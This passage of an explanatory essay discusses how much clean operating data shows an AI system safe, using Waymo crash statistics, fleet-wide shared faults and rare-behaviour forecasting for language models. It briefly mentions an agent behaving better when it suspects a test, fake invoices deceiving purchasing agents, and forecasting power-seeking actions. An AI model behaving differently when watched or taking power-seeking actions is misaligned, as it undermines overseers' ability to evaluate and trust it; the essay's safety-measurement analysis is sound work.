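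Agents may also differ from one another. Four agents with 3,000 clean sessions each have 12,000 in total, so the rule of three gives a reasonable upper limit of 0.025% on their average incident rate. For other copies, the prevalence bound applies. Four clean agents are consistent with up to 53% of such agents being bad, even if a bad agent would always be detected. If a bad agent causes an incident only once in 1,000 sessions, it has a 5% chance of causing none in 3,000, and the limit rises to 55%. Watching the same four agents forever would only bring the limit back down to 53%.

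### How many miles would prove a driverless car safe

Driverless cars have the longest records of any AI system that can kill people. Because the cars in a fleet share one driving system, they probably differ from one another much less than agents that write their own notes do, so it is reasonable to pool their miles for many purposes.

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that such a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. They used a human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years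 to cover that distance.

Measuring the death rate takes far longer than setting a limit on it. To estimate the rate to within 20%, researchers need about 96 deaths, because the relative margin of error is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the count. At the human rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which the same 100 cars would take about 400 years to drive.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show a car to be safe before its release, but their timescales depended on small test fleets. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers in December 2025, one participant accepted the figure of 8.8 billion miles but asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover that distance in 14 years. But a company with 100,000 cars on the road has already released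 them, so those miles could not show the cars to be safe before release.

### What Waymo has measured

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has now driven nearly as far as the lower of those two figures. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo's own safety data. Over the same distance on similar streets, human drivers would have had about 1,024 crashes that injured someone. Waymo's cars had about 183, or 82% fewer.

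With so many crashes, chance can't explain much of the result. The 95% interval for a count of 183 is about 157 to 212, a reduction of 79% to 85% if the human figure is exact. Crashes that caused a serious injury or death were 95% less common, but Waymo had only about three of them where human drivers would have had 58. The interval for that reduction is therefore wider, about 85% to 99%, though even 85% would be a large benefit.

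The human crash rate is less certain than these intervals suggest. Many minor injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% that police never hear about. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. That difference is larger than the margin of error from the crash counts, and more miles of driving wouldn't show which figure is right.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large reduction in crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. But the institute's results by city look quite different from Waymo's. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the institute found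 a reduction of 76% in Phoenix and only 35% in San Francisco. Waymo's data on injury crashes show reductions of 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco.

The two studies count different crashes, so they don't directly contradict each other. In Waymo's data, its cars have similar injury rates in Phoenix and San Francisco (0.56 and 0.67 per million miles), but the human rate is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. The 90% reduction in San Francisco therefore depends heavily on Waymo's estimate of the human rate there, which it adjusts for the parts of the city where its cars drive most. I trust the exact reduction in any one city less than the general finding that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers.

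Rarer outcomes are much harder to measure. Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with an expected 13 for human drivers, but the difference is not statistically significant. In an earlier peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found no significant increase in any of 11 crash types over 56.7 million miles. For the rare types, this result is weak evidence of safety, because a study this size could easily miss an increase.

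Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers the mileage too low for a statistically significant result. Kalra and Paddock's figures lead to the same conclusion. At the human death rate they use, 271.3 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths, so even a fleet with no deaths would fall just short of their threshold.

### The freeway suspension

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that in a separate incident, another car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway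 rides in all its cities.

Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and a nationwide pause. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), Waymo returned to freeways in July after updating its software to handle construction zones better. The department says the cars still continued to enter construction zones.

All of this is consistent with the 82% figure. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars have driven too few freeway miles to compare with human drivers. The recent incidents also caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in a count of injury crashes even if freeways were included. When a car drives past road workers without hitting anyone, it adds miles without an injury crash to the record, even though it has just shown a dangerous fault.

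### Failures that a whole fleet shares

Most injury crashes happen at different times and places and involve different road users, so they are close to independent. But the three cars near Burlingame met the same closure with the same driving system, and if one car misreads a closure, the next to arrive will probably misread it too. As evidence of how often the system fails at closures, the three cars are therefore closer to one observation than to three.

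Suppose two fleets of cars each cause 100 crashes a year on average. In the first, crashes happen independently, so the yearly count is usually close to 100. The second normally has no crashes, but each year there is a 1% chance that a fault in the software its cars share causes 10,000. The second fleet has about a 90% chance of having no crashes in its first ten years. If that happens, it will look far safer than the first fleet over those years, and driving more miles on the same roads would only strengthen that impression.

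For a shared fault, n in the rule of three should be the number of separate chances for the fault to appear, such as software releases or new kinds of road layout. If 20 releases have had no serious shared fault, up to 14% of future releases could still have one. Faults in each release show up sooner in a larger fleet, but the number of releases stays the same.

The danger here is that all the copies are the same, unlike the case of the four clean purchasing agents, where other copies might have been different. If a company runs 300 agents on one model, a single well-designed fake invoice may deceive all of them in the same week, and 300 clean records would not have made this much less likely.

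### How updates divide the record

Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions. It argues that dividing them would leave too little data for each version, and that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown so fast. The second point is largely right, since about four-fifths of the 271.3 million miles came after the period that Kusano and colleagues studied. But Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher who studied automated vehicles, told Sataua that the technology may have changed since many of those miles were recorded.

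How much this matters depends on how common the outcome is. Suppose one release drives 20 million miles before the next replaces it. The table shows what would happen if that release were only as safe as human drivers. The human rates for injuries come from Waymo, and those for deaths come from Kalra and Paddock.

| Outcome | Expected number in 20 million miles | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|
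| Crash with any injury | 75 | Practically zero |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 4.2 | 1.5% |
| Death | 0.2 | 80% |

Waymo would soon notice if a release caused injuries as often as human drivers do. It could easily miss a release that was five times as likely as earlier ones to cause a serious injury, because such a release would still have about a one-in-three chance of causing none. Waymo can learn almost nothing about the risk of deaths from a single release's record. It therefore relies on other evidence, including simulations, to approve a release.

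### Estimating behaviour too rare to see

Researchers can create the conditions for a rare event instead of waiting for it to happen. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system driving in their place. The system avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

An office could do the same with its purchasing agent. Suppose fraudsters approach the agent in one session out of 2,000, and it refuses all of 300 simulated approaches. The rule of three limits its failure rate in such sessions to 1%, so the rate across all sessions is at most 1 in 200,000. Showing this with ordinary sessions would take 600,000 of them without a failure. This works only if the simulated fraudsters are as persuasive as real ones, the agent doesn't behave better because it suspects a test,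 and the office knows how often real approaches occur. It also covers only the kind of failure the office thought to simulate.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs no list of dangerous situations. It starts from the probability that a particular query will produce the unwanted behaviour, which may be one in a million for most queries and much higher for a few. A researcher can estimate this probability even when the behaviour never appears in an ordinary test, for instance by calculating how likely the model is to write a specific harmful answer.

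The method then uses the highest probabilities in the test to predict the highest ones among many more queries. The natural logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink towards zero by a constant factor each time the number of queries is multiplied by a fixed amount. For example, if the highest probability is e⁻¹⁶ (one in 9 million) among 100 queries and e⁻⁸ (one in 3,000) among 10,000, the predicted highest probability among a million is e⁻⁴, or about 2%. In their tests, Jones and colleagues could forecast behaviours, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and power-seeking actions, across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had used.

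This improves on the rule of three, which can't distinguish a model that nearly misbehaved during a clean test from one that never came close. But it assumes that the test queries are a random sample of those the model will receive in use, and that the pattern continues beyond the range of the test. A new kind of query, or a user who deliberately searches for weaknesses, would violate the first assumption, and a new version of the model would need a new forecast.

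For a long-running agent, each "query" would have to include the agent's accumulated notes. An office could sample random moments from the agent's record and estimate the probability of a fraudulent payment at each one, but the forecast would cover only that agent.
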